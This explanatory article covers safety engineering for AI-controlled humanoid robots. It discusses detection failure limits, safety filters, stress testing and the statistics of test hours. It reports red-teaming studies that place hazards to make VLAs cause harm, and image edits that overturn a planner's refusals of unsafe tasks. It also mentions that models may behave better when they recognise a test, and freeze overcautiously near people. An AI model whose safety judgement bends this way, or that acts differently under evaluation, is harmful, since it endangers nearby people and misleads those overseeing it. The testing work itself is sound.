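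Other hazards have little to do with distance. A filter that uses only shapes cannot distinguish a hot pan from a cold one, so it may let the robot hold a hot pan half a metre from a child. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests filters that take natural-language instructions about what to avoid. These filters reduced collisions, but collision rates stayed high in the grabbing and wiping tasks when the filters had to find the obstacles in camera images. A person or another AI model also has to identify the pan as hot before giving the instruction.

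Attackers are a further problem: Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, found that safety filters on humanoid robots could be defeated.

### When AI detects the person

A conventional safety scanner detects that something is within a certain distance, but not what it is, so a robot using one has to slow down for pallets as well as people. With a camera and an AI model that recognises people, the robot could walk past the pallet without slowing down. But if the robot keeps its speed because the AI detects nobody, the AI has become part of the safety function, and failing to detect a person is a dangerous failure.

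PFHD doesn't capture this, because an AI detector can overlook someone while every part is working. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) adapts a method from a standard for safety sensors, which in simplified form is:

permitted misses per encounter = permitted dangerous failures per hour ÷ encounters per hour

PL d permits at most one dangerous failure per million hours. If someone steps into the humanoid's path once every 200 hours, the detector must miss no more than 2 people in 10,000. If someone does so every hour, it must miss no more than one in a million. In practice the detector's limit is stricter, because failures in the rest of the stopping system also count toward the total.

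A camera takes many images during each encounter, so engineers also need a limit per image. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives such a limit for an aviation system that detects signs, starting from a limit of 2 misses in 10,000 operations. The conversion is easy to get wrong because errors in successive images may not be independent. If a detector misses a person in one image out of ten, and the robot fails to stop only after four misses in a row, the risk would be one in 10,000 if the errors were independent. But a worker crouching in shadow looks much the same in all four images, so a detector that misses the first will probably miss the rest. Testers should therefore count not images but separate encounters, with different people, clothes, postures and lighting.

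A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (2023), a study of driverless freight trains, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska conclude that a single detector based on machine learning can't reach SIL 3, which is roughly equivalent to PL e. They propose using two independent detectors and treating the track as blocked if either reports an obstacle. If each missed one obstacle in 100, both would miss the same one only once in 10,000, provided a statistical test confirms that their errors are independent. A false alarm from either detector would also stop the train, so unnecessary stops would be more common.

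ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, are drafting a specification for such systems, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, the first part will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard AI systems, and AI used to design safety functions. The specification covers similar topics to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that describes methods but doesn't set requirements. The new specification's worked examples were still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project page.

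The chipmaker NVIDIA already sells a robot safety platform called Halos. The details here come from the company. The platform's computer has a "safety island", a section with its own power supply and clock that is physically separate from the processors running the AI. Cameras around the site track people and vehicles, and a program checks for conditions that may make the AI unreliable, such as dimmed lights or steam on a lens. When it detects such a condition, the robot goes back to relying on its onboard safety functions.

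NVIDIA describes the island as capable of SIL 3, but that grade applies to the hardware, not to the AI model that has to spot the worker. NVIDIA's announcement gives no figure for how often the system misses people. Agility Robotics plans to run Digit 5's human detection on this computer. The company argues that makers should measure how well such AI performs, including whether it detects its own failures, and keep monitoring it after release. Those are the right requirements, and buyers should ask Agility for its results. Google DeepMind, by contrast, says that its own human-detection feature is not a safety-rated system.

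Halos can also switch safeguards off. In NVIDIA's example, a driverless forklift keeps stopping inside a trailer because its sensors wrongly register the walls and cargo as obstacles. When the site's cameras show nobody in the loading area, the system temporarily mutes the forklift's own safety functions. The certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected this safety concept. Muting these functions would save a lot of time, but if the cameras then miss a worker, the forklift's own sensors no longer act as a backup.

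### Should safety depend on the AI model?

In *AI robots can go rogue*, an opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School, Barez (2026) argues for safeguards that are separate from the AI model's decisions, so that they work even when the model is wrong. Examples include zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake. The proposal responds to work in which Barez and colleagues used text prompts alone to get a range of AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things, although the robots refused openly malicious orders.

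This is convincing for collisions, because a minimum distance is easy to state and an engineer can test it without knowing anything about the VLA. But Barez also points out that tilting a kettle is the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A layer that uses only positions and speeds can't distinguish the two. It could block pouring anywhere near people, but then a care robot couldn't make tea for someone sitting at the table.

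Recognising many such dangers requires an understanding of the scene. In a Google DeepMind demonstration, the company's model watched a video of a child near an electrical outlet, identified the risk of electric shock and estimated the last moment at which someone could intervene. A filter that limits the robot's own movements would not have detected this danger, because the robot wasn't the source of it.

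Complete separation is impossible because the filter needs information about what the robot may touch. A filter that kept the arm away from everything would never let it pick up a box. Wilkinson and colleagues use the task description to identify the target object and remove it from the filter's map, and they suggest that an AI model could choose the target instead. If that model chose the wrong object, the filter would let the arm touch it.

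Narrowing what a robot is permitted to do limits the damage it can cause. Liu and colleagues had a simulated G1 press a button with its finger. Six of 9 runs were safe and successful when the filter let any part of the robot touch the button, compared with all 9 when it allowed only the fingertip.

A sensible compromise is to let the AI model add restrictions but never remove them. If it recognised a hot pan, it could raise the minimum distance from 0.5 to 1.0 metre, which would halve the permitted approach speed at 1.5 metres. If it failed to recognise the pan, the 0.5-metre minimum would still apply. False alarms would slow the work, and a model that flagged danger everywhere would stop it. NVIDIA's muting breaks this rule because it lets an AI model's output relax a safeguard.

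A robot that helps someone out of bed can't fully follow the rule either, because it has to cross the minimum distance to do its job. The trusted layer could then limit force and speed instead of distance, at levels the AI can't raise.

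## Stress testing the robot before release

Stress tests look for situations in which a robot's safeguards fail, such as when a safety filter receives a false distance or an AI model doesn't recognise a hot pan. A team would normally begin with software-only tests, which are cheap and can't hurt anyone, and then try the worst cases on a real robot. The reasoning model's judgement also needs testing, since it determines which tasks the robot attempts.

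### Feeding the software bad data

In fault injection, testers feed a program abnormal inputs until it misbehaves. A robot's software consists of many programs that send each other messages, so a tester can intercept a message and change one value in it.

For example, a faulty distance sensor might report "not a number" (NaN), a special value that computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. Suppose the humanoid's software stops the robot if a person is less than 0.5 metres away. Any such comparison with NaN is false, so the robot keeps walking. If the programmer had instead allowed the robot to walk only when the distance is at least 0.5 metres, NaN would stop it.

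Carnegie Mellon University's ASTAA project tested 17 robotic systems in this way over five years, including humanoids, industrial arms and driverless vehicles. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) analysed more than 150 of the bugs, from 11 projects. One robot had almost exactly the NaN problem described above. When its measured speed became NaN, the software did not detect that the robot was over its speed limit, and the robot kept accelerating. Another vehicle could break its speed limit only in reverse, because the software compared the limit with a negative number.

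ASTAA lets the robot run normally and then, during a randomly chosen period, replaces one value in certain messages with one from a list of values known to cause problems, such as NaN or infinity. Meanwhile, a monitor checks that the robot follows safety rules, such as never moving while the emergency stop is engaged. Of the 133 bugs that the researchers could classify this way, 74 appeared only if the robot had also received ordinary messages to start it up or keep it running after the fault.

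Most of the bugs were easy to trigger. A single bad value in one field triggered 42 per cent of them, and another 22 per cent needed several bad values in one message. Simple checks on incoming data, such as rejecting NaN or a negative length, would have caught all but 14 of the bugs. Tests of individual components found more than half of them, so a team can start testing long before the robot is complete. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Stress Testing Autonomous Systems* recommends using the tool at any point in development. The team can also repeat the same tests after every software update.

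Testers who watch only for crashes will miss some of the most dangerous bugs. The robot often stops moving when its program crashes, but it can keep moving too fast if the program ignores its speed limit. Crashes and freezes made up about 69 per cent of the bugs in the analysis, but many of the systems had no written safety rules to check. In one system that had such rules, 64 per cent of the bugs broke a safety rule without causing a crash or freeze.

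The study doesn't show that ASTAA finds more bugs than other methods, because the researchers had no data for a comparison. They also couldn't disclose results for some of the 17 systems. The bigger limitation for a capable robot is that a VLA can misjudge a camera image even when the image contains no invalid data.

### Searching a simulator for the smallest safety margin

A simulator can run thousands of encounters between a robot and a person overnight. If testers choose the encounters at random, however, most will be uneventful. An automated search uses the result of each run to choose the next one:

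1. List what can vary, such as when a worker steps out, how fast they walk and how tall the robot's box is, and set a realistic range for each.
2. Define the safety margin, for example the smallest distance between the robot and the worker during the run, minus the 0.5 metres the robot must keep.
3. Simulate a batch of random scenarios and record the margin in each.
4. Take the scenario with the smallest margin, make several slightly altered copies and simulate those.
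5. Keep whichever scenario now has the smallest margin and repeat step 4.
6. Stop when the margin falls below zero, which is a failure, or when the margin stops shrinking. Then start again from a different scenario, because a worse failure may lie elsewhere.

Suppose the humanoid walks down an aisle at 1 metre per second with a tall box that hides a worker from its cameras. The worker starts 3 metres to one side of the robot's path and crosses it at 1.5 metres per second, 10 metres from where the robot started. Only the worker's start time varies between tests. If the worker sets off 2 seconds after the robot, the two come no closer than 5.0 metres. If the worker sets off after 5 seconds, the closest distance is 2.5 metres. The search follows this trend to longer delays and finds a collision at 8 seconds. A tester who recorded only whether there was a collision would have seen two passes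 and not known which delay to try next.

In this example, the robot breaches the 0.5-metre limit if the worker sets off within about 0.6 seconds before or after the worst moment. If the possible timings cover 12 seconds, the failure would occur in about one random run in ten. But if it also requires three other conditions, each present in a tenth of runs, it would occur in only about one run in 10,000.

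The choice of margin affects what the search can find. A robot that passes a person at a safe distance may have detected them, or it may have avoided them only by chance. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a simulated benchmark with 13 categories of hazard, therefore also records how long the robot is exposed to risk and how much unsafe behaviour accumulates during the task. A search using those measures could find a robot that repeatedly drifts too close before it recovers.

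A search works best when the margin shrinks gradually. Suppose the robot brakes perfectly with boxes up to 60 centimetres tall but cannot see over taller ones. Every run with a shorter box would have a comfortable margin, so the results would not steer the search toward taller boxes. Testers should also try the extremes of each range by hand.

The simulator can be wrong, for instance about floor friction, which mattered a lot for the G1's stop monitor. The team should therefore repeat the worst simulated encounters on the real robot, with a padded dummy in place of the worker.

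### Video models as simulators

A conventional simulator needs a digital model of every object in the scene and handles soft objects and people poorly. Its pictures also look different from real camera images, which can change how a VLA behaves. Closing that gap can take months of expert work, according to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a study by Google DeepMind's robotics team. The team used an AI video generator instead of a conventional simulator.

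The team first trained the generator, Veo 2, on recordings of robots. The generator takes the current images from the robot's four cameras and the movements the VLA has commanded, and produces the images the cameras would capture next. The VLA responds to those images with new movements, and the cycle continues for eight seconds. To test a hazard, such as a hand near the gripper, without putting anyone at risk, a tester describes it in words and an image editor adds it to the first image.

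The researchers compared the generated videos with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. They used eight versions of a VLA and five tabletop tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag. People judged whether each attempt succeeded. For familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved.

The team then added a coloured cloth, a small soft toy or a large one to the scenes, or asked the robot to handle an unfamiliar object. The simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most. For the best VLA version, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, though this figure is based on only a handful of conditions. The videos also showed why the VLA failed with unfamiliar objects. When told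 to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it reached for a banana.

These results support using the simulator to choose between two versions of a VLA, but not to estimate how often either will fail once deployed. The low predictions don't provide a safety margin either, because if the simulated robot is clumsier than the real one, it may fail to reach a knife that the real robot would pick up.

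For the safety tests, the team used AI to propose scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request. A second check kept only scenes where recognising the danger required both the picture and the request. In one, someone told the robot, "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The team recreated these scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour.

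This shows that the simulator can find real problems, but the study gives examples of unsafe behaviour, not a rate. The generator also makes mistakes. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another, and contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate. Eight seconds is also too short for many jobs, since the box-carrying humanoid needs 20 seconds just to walk down its aisle. A video of a gripper touching a hand doesn't show whether the force was 20 newtons or 200, so the team still has to measure contact forces on a real machine.

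### Placing hazards in the robot's path

In red teaming, testers act as opponents and try to make a system fail. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) red-teamed vision-language-action models (VLAs) by placing a hazardous object in the scene. They didn't change the instruction or tamper with the camera images, so a robot could encounter the same situation on an untidy table.

The method first records how the robot's gripper moves during the normal task. It then puts an object, such as a knife, where the gripper passes, closes or repeatedly moves back and forth, and checks that the robot could still complete the task safely. If the VLA avoids the intended harm, the method moves the object about a centimetre closer to the relevant point on the gripper's path and tries again, up to ten times.

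The researchers tested six VLAs on simulated household tasks. The harms included damaged objects, misuse of dangerous items and damage to the robot. The table shows how often each VLA caused the intended harm and how often it completed its task in the same scenes.

| VLA | Caused the harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.9% | 39.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.5% | 44.7% |
| VLA-Adapter | 89.9% | 48.4% |
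| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 91.6% | 45.3% |
| π0 | 93.2% | 54.6% |
| π0.5 | 95.5% | 62.1% |

The researchers built these scenes to cause failures, so the failure rates don't predict how often the robots would do harm in an ordinary kitchen. Even before the researchers adjusted the scenes to suit a particular VLA, though, a single trial caused the harm 38.7 to 57.0 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Harms that required one event to follow another were harder to provoke, with an average rate of 66.1 per cent after the search.

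The more capable VLAs were less safe. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1 per cent of the tasks that had no added hazards, compared with OpenVLA's 76.5 per cent, yet it caused harm far more often. A likely reason is that a weak model often fails before it reaches the hazard. A low rate of unsafe behaviour is therefore reassuring only if the robot also completes its tasks.

The researchers checked the result on real Franka arms controlled by π0 and π0.5. The arms normally completed three simple tasks, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, more than 90 per cent of the time. The team then put a knife on the target object or stood cups along the arm's route. In ten trials per task, the robots grasped the knife or knocked over the cups more than 80 per cent of the time. The test was small, but it makes the simulated failures hard to dismiss as quirks of the simulator.

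RedVLA tests robot arms at a table, adding one object at a time. To test the box-carrying humanoid, a team would have to apply the same idea to walking, for example by leaving a tool bag where the robot usually steps when it turns. Tests should also include deliberate interference. *When the World Is the Test Suite* points out that attackers can use either the instructions a robot receives or what its cameras capture, so testing one reveals little about the other.

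### Testing whether the AI recognises danger

A VLA that moves skilfully can still carry out a foolish plan. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether AI models recognise physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, with 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions based on pictures of real scenes and hospital injury reports.

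ASIMOV-2.0 followed in September 2025. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 images paired with limits on what the robot may do. The leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the most likely injury in 92.3 per cent of the written scenarios on average. They were less good at judging how an action would affect the danger, where the best score was about 74 per cent. Some did worse still at recognising risks in videos, where accuracy was 27 percentage points lower than for text with Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower with GPT-5.

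The image test gives the model a rule, for example that the robot may lift up to 10 kilograms with one arm and up to 20 with both, and asks it to point to everything the robot can lift. An answer that includes even one object that breaks the rule is a violation. Violation rates ranged from 38.6 to 75 per cent, or roughly 63 to 123 of the 164 images. Errors were most common with rules about the shape and type of the gripper. A model that never pointed to anything would have a violation rate of zero, so the rate needs to appear beside a measure of how many safe objects the model finds.

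The videos also tested timing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment when someone could prevent the injury were off by 0.75 seconds on average. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in that time. Newer models have replaced all the models tested, so the scores are mainly useful as a baseline.

Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic with Gemini Robotics ER 2 in July 2026. The earlier benchmarks tested a model's answers to questions, whereas this one tests the model as a robot's planner. According to Parada, it measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls (requests for another program, such as the VLA, to act), predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. These are closer to the decisions a robot makes at work, such as whether to ask a person before moving a leaking box.

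Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 outperformed its predecessor and other leading models on two further tests, one on following safety instructions and the other on detecting nearby people. They present the scores in a chart and refer readers to a separate safety report for details of ASIMOV-Agentic. *ARC* (2026), a paper on governing robots, lists a report, *Gemini Robotics 2: Safety Evaluations*, dated 29 July 2026. ER 2's model card gives no safety scores and refers to the same chart and report.

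A model can outperform others and still be too unreliable for a safety function. Missing one person in ten is better than missing one in five, but both rates far exceed the 2 misses in 10,000 that PL d allowed in the earlier warehouse example. Google DeepMind bans safety-critical use of ER 2, which is consistent with this gap.

### Refusals that change with the scene

In *Refusals That Bend*, an outside team (Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) tested how often ER 2 refuses unsafe tasks. They gave the model a written list of safety rules and 1,121 tasks, each made up of an instruction and a picture, from a dataset whose creators had labelled every task unsafe. ER 2 refused 846 of the tasks, or about 75 per cent.

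The researchers then used an image editor to add one everyday object to the picture and asked again, trying 20 objects for each task. At least one object overturned the refusal in 171 of the 846 tasks, or 20.2 per cent. In one case, ER 2 had refused to put travel bags beside a fire exit and had named the risk. It planned to carry every bag to the exit after the researchers added a stack of books to the picture, and did the same when they added an orange instead.

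The model's answers can vary by chance, so the researchers also repeated each question with the original picture. This overturned 0.24 per cent of refusals, while the average added object overturned more than 5 per cent. The type of object mattered little. In a subset of 192 tasks, objects that an AI model had chosen to weaken the refusal overturned it 20.7 per cent of the time, compared with 19.0 per cent for items from a fixed list of household objects.

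Whether ER 2 kept refusing depended on the task. It usually did when the instruction mentioned an obvious hazard, such as fire or chemicals, or when the picture already showed one. The fragile refusals tended to involve a harmless-sounding instruction and an ordinary scene that were dangerous only in combination. Warehouse instructions often have this form. For example, "Put the box by the door" sounds harmless but is dangerous if the door is a fire exit. A safety filter wouldn't help either, because the robot can block an exit without coming near anyone.

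Testers can look for fragile refusals without querying the robot's model thousands of times. Lin and colleagues had a small, freely available model judge the same tasks, and measured how much its answers shifted when they added noise to the picture. Of the 50 tasks with the largest shifts, 34 had refusals that an object could overturn, compared with about ten expected in a random sample of 50.

The study tested a single planner on edited pictures, and another AI model judged whether its plans were unsafe. No robot carried out the plans. A real orange on the floor might have a smaller or larger effect, since the lighting and camera angle would also change. The finding still undermines a common safety test, in which the tester shows a model one picture of each hazard and records a pass if the model refuses.

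A single question also can't show whether a model will keep following its rules during a long shift. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) presents a benchmark for AI models that direct a humanoid working with people. The model receives five safety rules only once, at the start. One rule limits the robot to 30 per cent of its maximum speed when a person is within 1 metre. A separate program monitors whether the model complies.

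Rules with fixed numbers are a sensible place to start because anyone can check the result. But they are also the rules a safety controller could enforce without the AI model. Planned additions to the benchmark include rules that depend on context, which would better test what the model contributes.

### Telling a good test from a show

A maker that chooses the scenarios, runs the robot and scores its performance can get a flattering result without being dishonest, because its engineers will tend to think of the dangers they have already designed for. The Veo study used Google's VLA, Google's simulator and Google's choice of tasks, so much of its credibility comes from the real trials. Lin and colleagues had less reason to avoid ER 2's weaknesses. A buyer should want outsiders to choose at least some of the scenarios, after the maker has stopped changing the software.

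A failure rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. In Lin and colleagues' main experiment, 20.2 per cent of refusals were reversed by at least one object, but only 5.5 per cent of the 16,425 individual trials with a clear result ended in an unsafe plan. Both figures are correct, and a company could quote whichever suited it. Readers also need to know how many scenarios the testers tried, how they chose them and how many times they ran each one. Hansen and Xu state that ER 2 successfully halts a humanoid when someone is nearby, without giving any of this information.

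Alarming results need the same scrutiny as reassuring ones. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, controlling a real robot arm, completed a harmful action in all five tasks, each tried once. A model that did so only 55 per cent of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of the same result. Five trials are enough to show that the problem exists, but showing that a robot is safe takes far more evidence, because testers have to rule out rare failures.

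After a failed test, the maker will change the robot and run the test again. A pass then shows that the robot can handle that scenario, but perhaps not a similar one. Zhang and colleagues built a guard that monitors a VLA's internal signals and halts the robot when it predicts harm. The table shows how well the guard worked on tasks like those in its training data and on two tasks that the researchers had kept out of that data.

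| | Familiar tasks | Held-back tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without the guard | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Harm with the guard | 31.4% | 46.7% |
| Loss of success on ordinary tasks | 4.1 points | 10.0 points |

The guard helped in both cases, but someone who saw only the first column would expect too much of it. Jindal and colleagues' work has a similar weakness. They trained a model on 200 extra examples and achieved the lowest violation rate on their image test, but the same process generated both the examples and the test, so the improvement may not carry over to a warehouse's own rules. Testers should keep some scenarios secret from the developers and replace them once the developers have seen the results.

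Testers also need to check simulated results against reality, both for false alarms and for missed dangers. The Veo team used real props to reproduce unsafe behaviour found in the simulator, which shows that those warnings were correct but not how many dangers the simulator missed. To find that out, testers need to start with failures on real robots and check whether the simulator would have predicted them.

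AI models may also behave differently around real people. *LEASH* (2026), which introduces a safety benchmark for AI-controlled robots, found that some models become overly cautious when people are near a physical robot. A humanoid that freezes whenever someone walks past will block the aisle, and staff may look for a way to override it. A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, and none of these precautions would reliably reveal that.

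For the box-carrying humanoid, a convincing report might describe 50,000 simulated crossings that produced 12 kinds of failure, nine of which recurred in tests with a padded dummy in a real aisle. It might also describe 400 crossings run by an outside laboratory, which found two failures that had not appeared in simulation. A buyer would learn much more from such a report than from a video of the robot stopping smoothly for one of its engineers.

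## Deciding whether the test evidence is enough

A robot that has never seriously hurt anyone may be safe, or it may not have operated long enough for an accident to happen. The rarer the harm has to be, the more hours of operation are needed to tell which is true. For the worst injuries, this is usually far more hours than a maker can collect before release.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a robot causes serious injuries at random, at an average rate of r per hour. Its chance of working n hours without causing one is e^(−rn). Statisticians usually reject any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they can't reject is the 95 per cent upper bound:

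e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3.0 and r ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. If the robot has caused one injury, the calculation also has to include the chance of exactly one, which is rn × e^(−rn):

(1 + rn) × e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 4.7 and r ≈ 4.7/n

According to Claims Journal, Agility's humanoids have worked more than 65,000 hours and currently operate at nine customer sites. If they caused no serious injuries, the upper bound on the serious injury rate is about one per 22,000 hours. With one injury, it would be about one per 14,000 hours. The true rate could be far lower, but the record alone can't show that. At one injury per 22,000 hours, the earlier fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 5,000 hours a year, would seriously injure about 230 people a year.

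One possible benchmark is the risk that people already face at work. The US had 3.3 fatal work injuries per 100,000 full-time workers in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026). The Bureau counts a full-time year as 2,000 hours, so this is one death per 61 million hours worked. Injuries and illnesses that keep people off work are much more common. Private industry had 0.8 per 100 full-time workers in 2025, or one per 250,000 hours, according to the Bureau's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026).

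| Rate to demonstrate | Hours needed with no event | Hours needed with one event | Time for 1,000 robots with no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 250,000 hours (US injuries and illnesses with time off work) | 750,000 | 1.2 million | 8 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 4.7 million | 7 months |
| 1 in 61 million hours (US deaths at work) | 182 million | 287 million | 36 years |

Even the last row is a lenient target. A robot that killed once in 61 million hours would double the risk of dying at work for someone who spent every shift beside it. The national total of 5,070 worker deaths in 2024 includes road crashes, falls and overdoses. Only 213 of those workers were struck, caught or crushed by running machinery, which is roughly one death per 1.4 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need more than 800 years to demonstrate a rate that low.

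### The original argument about driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. US roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* gives a slightly higher death rate of 1.19 for 2024, which would reduce the distance to about 252 million miles.

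Real fleets will have some fatal crashes, and makers want to show that their cars are better than human drivers. If the cars' death rate were 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers, a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. For a 5 per cent difference, the test would take 215 billion miles. More common harms take fewer miles to test. About 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

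Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't establish the safety of driverless cars before release. They recommended pilot studies, other test methods and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in. A large fleet can drive the distance needed after release, as Waymo's has since done, but by then the public is already exposed to the risk.

Safety engineers still argue about the calculation, as in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange on their mailing list. Philip Koopman, a professor who specialises in driverless vehicles, called the RAND paper dated and listed ways in which counting miles can mislead. Software updates and changed surroundings may make earlier miles irrelevant, the human benchmark is hard to pin down, and companies can choose the figures that suit them. Ladkin (2025) replied that neither the questions nor the calculations had dated, and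 that aerospace researchers had made the same argument more than 20 years before RAND. Strigini (2025) agreed with Koopman that conditions normally change, but defended the calculation as a best case, because a safety claim that fails even when every mile counts in full is certainly too optimistic.

*Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues* (Koopman, 2023) compares robotaxi companies' early declarations of victory to receiving a medal after the first mile or so of a marathon. On that scale, 65,000 hours out of 3 million is a little over half a mile.

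### Why some hours count for less

The hours Agility's robots have worked behind barriers are weak evidence about work among people, especially for Digit 5, which has new legs and sensors. *ARC*, a start-up's proposal for deciding which tasks a robot may do at which site, would not count evidence from a controlled industrial site towards permission to work in a care home, or evidence from a care home towards permission to work in a private household.

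A software update can change the injury rate measured in earlier hours of operation. Suppose the fleet of 1,000 robots receives a new VLA every month, and only hours on the current version count. The fleet then logs about 417,000 hours on each version, so a month without an injury shows only that the injury rate is below 1 in 139,000 hours. With monthly updates, the fleet could run for decades without demonstrating a rate below 1 in a million hours.

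Discarding all the old test hours is too strict if an update only changes the text on the robot's screen. But keeping them all assumes the new version is as safe as the old one, which is what the maker has to show. Evidence about the padding still applies after a change of VLA, but evidence about the emergency stop is less secure, because the new VLA might walk faster or lean further, and the balancing software would then have to stop the robot from postures that nobody has tested. *ARC* caps a robot's independence according to how its software changes. Robots with frozen software or controlled updates can earn the most independence, and those that learn from the whole fleet can earn the least, unless each site controls the changes.

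The rule of three also assumes that every hour is an independent trial, but robots running the same software have the same software faults. A thousand robots could collect about 3 million hours between April and October without facing low winter sun. If the sun blinds their cameras in November, robots at many sites could fail in the same week. The number of different sites therefore matters as well as the number of hours. If nine randomly chosen sites all lack some feature that makes the robot fail, up to 28 per cent of all sites could still have that feature, by Kalra and Paddock's formula.

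Test records can also mislead buyers through selection. Suppose ten makers' robots all injure people at the same average rate, once in 65,000 hours. By chance, about four of the ten makers will get through their first 65,000 hours without an injury, and buyers will see those makers' records in advertisements.

Small samples can also make a threshold much weaker than it seems. *ARC* suggests at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours for one level of independence in institutions such as care homes, but acknowledges that nobody has validated these figures. A robot that needed one intervention in 400 hours would just pass, yet the upper bound on its true rate would be about 1.2 interventions per 100 hours, nearly five times the limit. Showing that a robot meets the limit would take 1,200 hours without any interventions.

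### Adding what engineers already know

Before a robot starts work, engineers have some confidence in it from its design and earlier tests. Strigini argues that their confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on this starting point. In 1993, Strigini and Bev Littlewood gave the example of aircraft, which had a target of less than one accident in a billion hours. The hours flown before certification added almost nothing to the engineers' existing confidence.

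Test hours without an injury can quickly rule out a very dangerous robot, but they hardly distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. In a simplified example, engineers are 90 per cent sure that a robot injures someone only once in 10 million hours, and otherwise think it does so once in 100,000 hours. After 65,000 hours without an injury, their confidence should rise only to about 94 per cent. If the worse possibility were once in 10,000 hours, their confidence would rise to more than 99.9 per cent.

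Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a cautious version of this reasoning for driverless cars in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*. It lets engineers use limited prior knowledge without making the result dangerously optimistic. Some safety targets are still too demanding to verify in practice.

### Near misses

Near misses are more common than injuries, so they give an earlier signal. Automotive Fleet reported that Google's driverless test cars averaged 785 miles between one type of human takeover in late 2014 and 5,318 miles a year later. A change that large can be seen long before a change in deaths could be measured. If one near miss in 100 leads to a serious injury, a robot with fewer than one near miss in 10,000 hours would seriously injure someone less than once in a million hours. Demonstrating that would take 30,000 hours without a near miss, instead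 of 3 million hours without an injury.

However, the ratio of 1 injury per 100 near misses has to come from other evidence. Suppose a fleet has 100 near misses and no injuries in 65,000 hours. From these figures alone, up to 3 in 100 near misses could lead to injury. Multiplying that by the near-miss rate gives an upper bound of 3 injuries in 65,000 hours, which is the same bound the clean record gives without counting near misses. The ratio can also change, for example if an update makes the robot walk faster.

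A single event can still reveal a fault without anyone calculating a ratio. The robotaxi company Cruise filed a recall after one of its cars hit a city bus from behind, even though the crash caused only minor damage and no injuries. In *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, Cruise explains that it did not expect its cars to do this under any conditions. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, also counts blocking a fire engine or passing a stopped school bus as a safety incident, whether or not anyone gets hurt. By the same standard, a humanoid robot that leaves a box across a fire exit has caused a safety incident.

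### Making rare failures common in simulation

Running robots repeatedly to find rare failures is expensive and may still miss them, the MIT engineer Chuchu Fan points out in Machine Design's *In Robotics Adoption, Safety Is Just as Important as Capability*. Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality, then corrects the estimated failure rate for that difference.

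Take the earlier aisle example, in which a collision requires bad timing and three other conditions, say a tall box, dim light and a wet floor. Each of the four occurs independently in a tenth of crossings, so ordinary sampling would produce one collision in 10,000 runs on average, and often none. Importance sampling works as follows:

1. Include each of the three conditions in half of the simulated runs instead of a tenth.
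2. All three now occur together in one run in eight. A tenth of those runs also have the bad timing, so 10,000 runs produce about 125 collisions.
3. Each condition is five times as common as in reality, so count each collision as 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 0.008.
4. Add up the weighted collisions: 125 × 0.008 = 1. The estimate is one collision in 10,000 crossings, as it should be.

Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million runs to be equally precise. If someone crosses the robot's path once every 200 hours, the estimate corresponds to one collision in 2 million hours.

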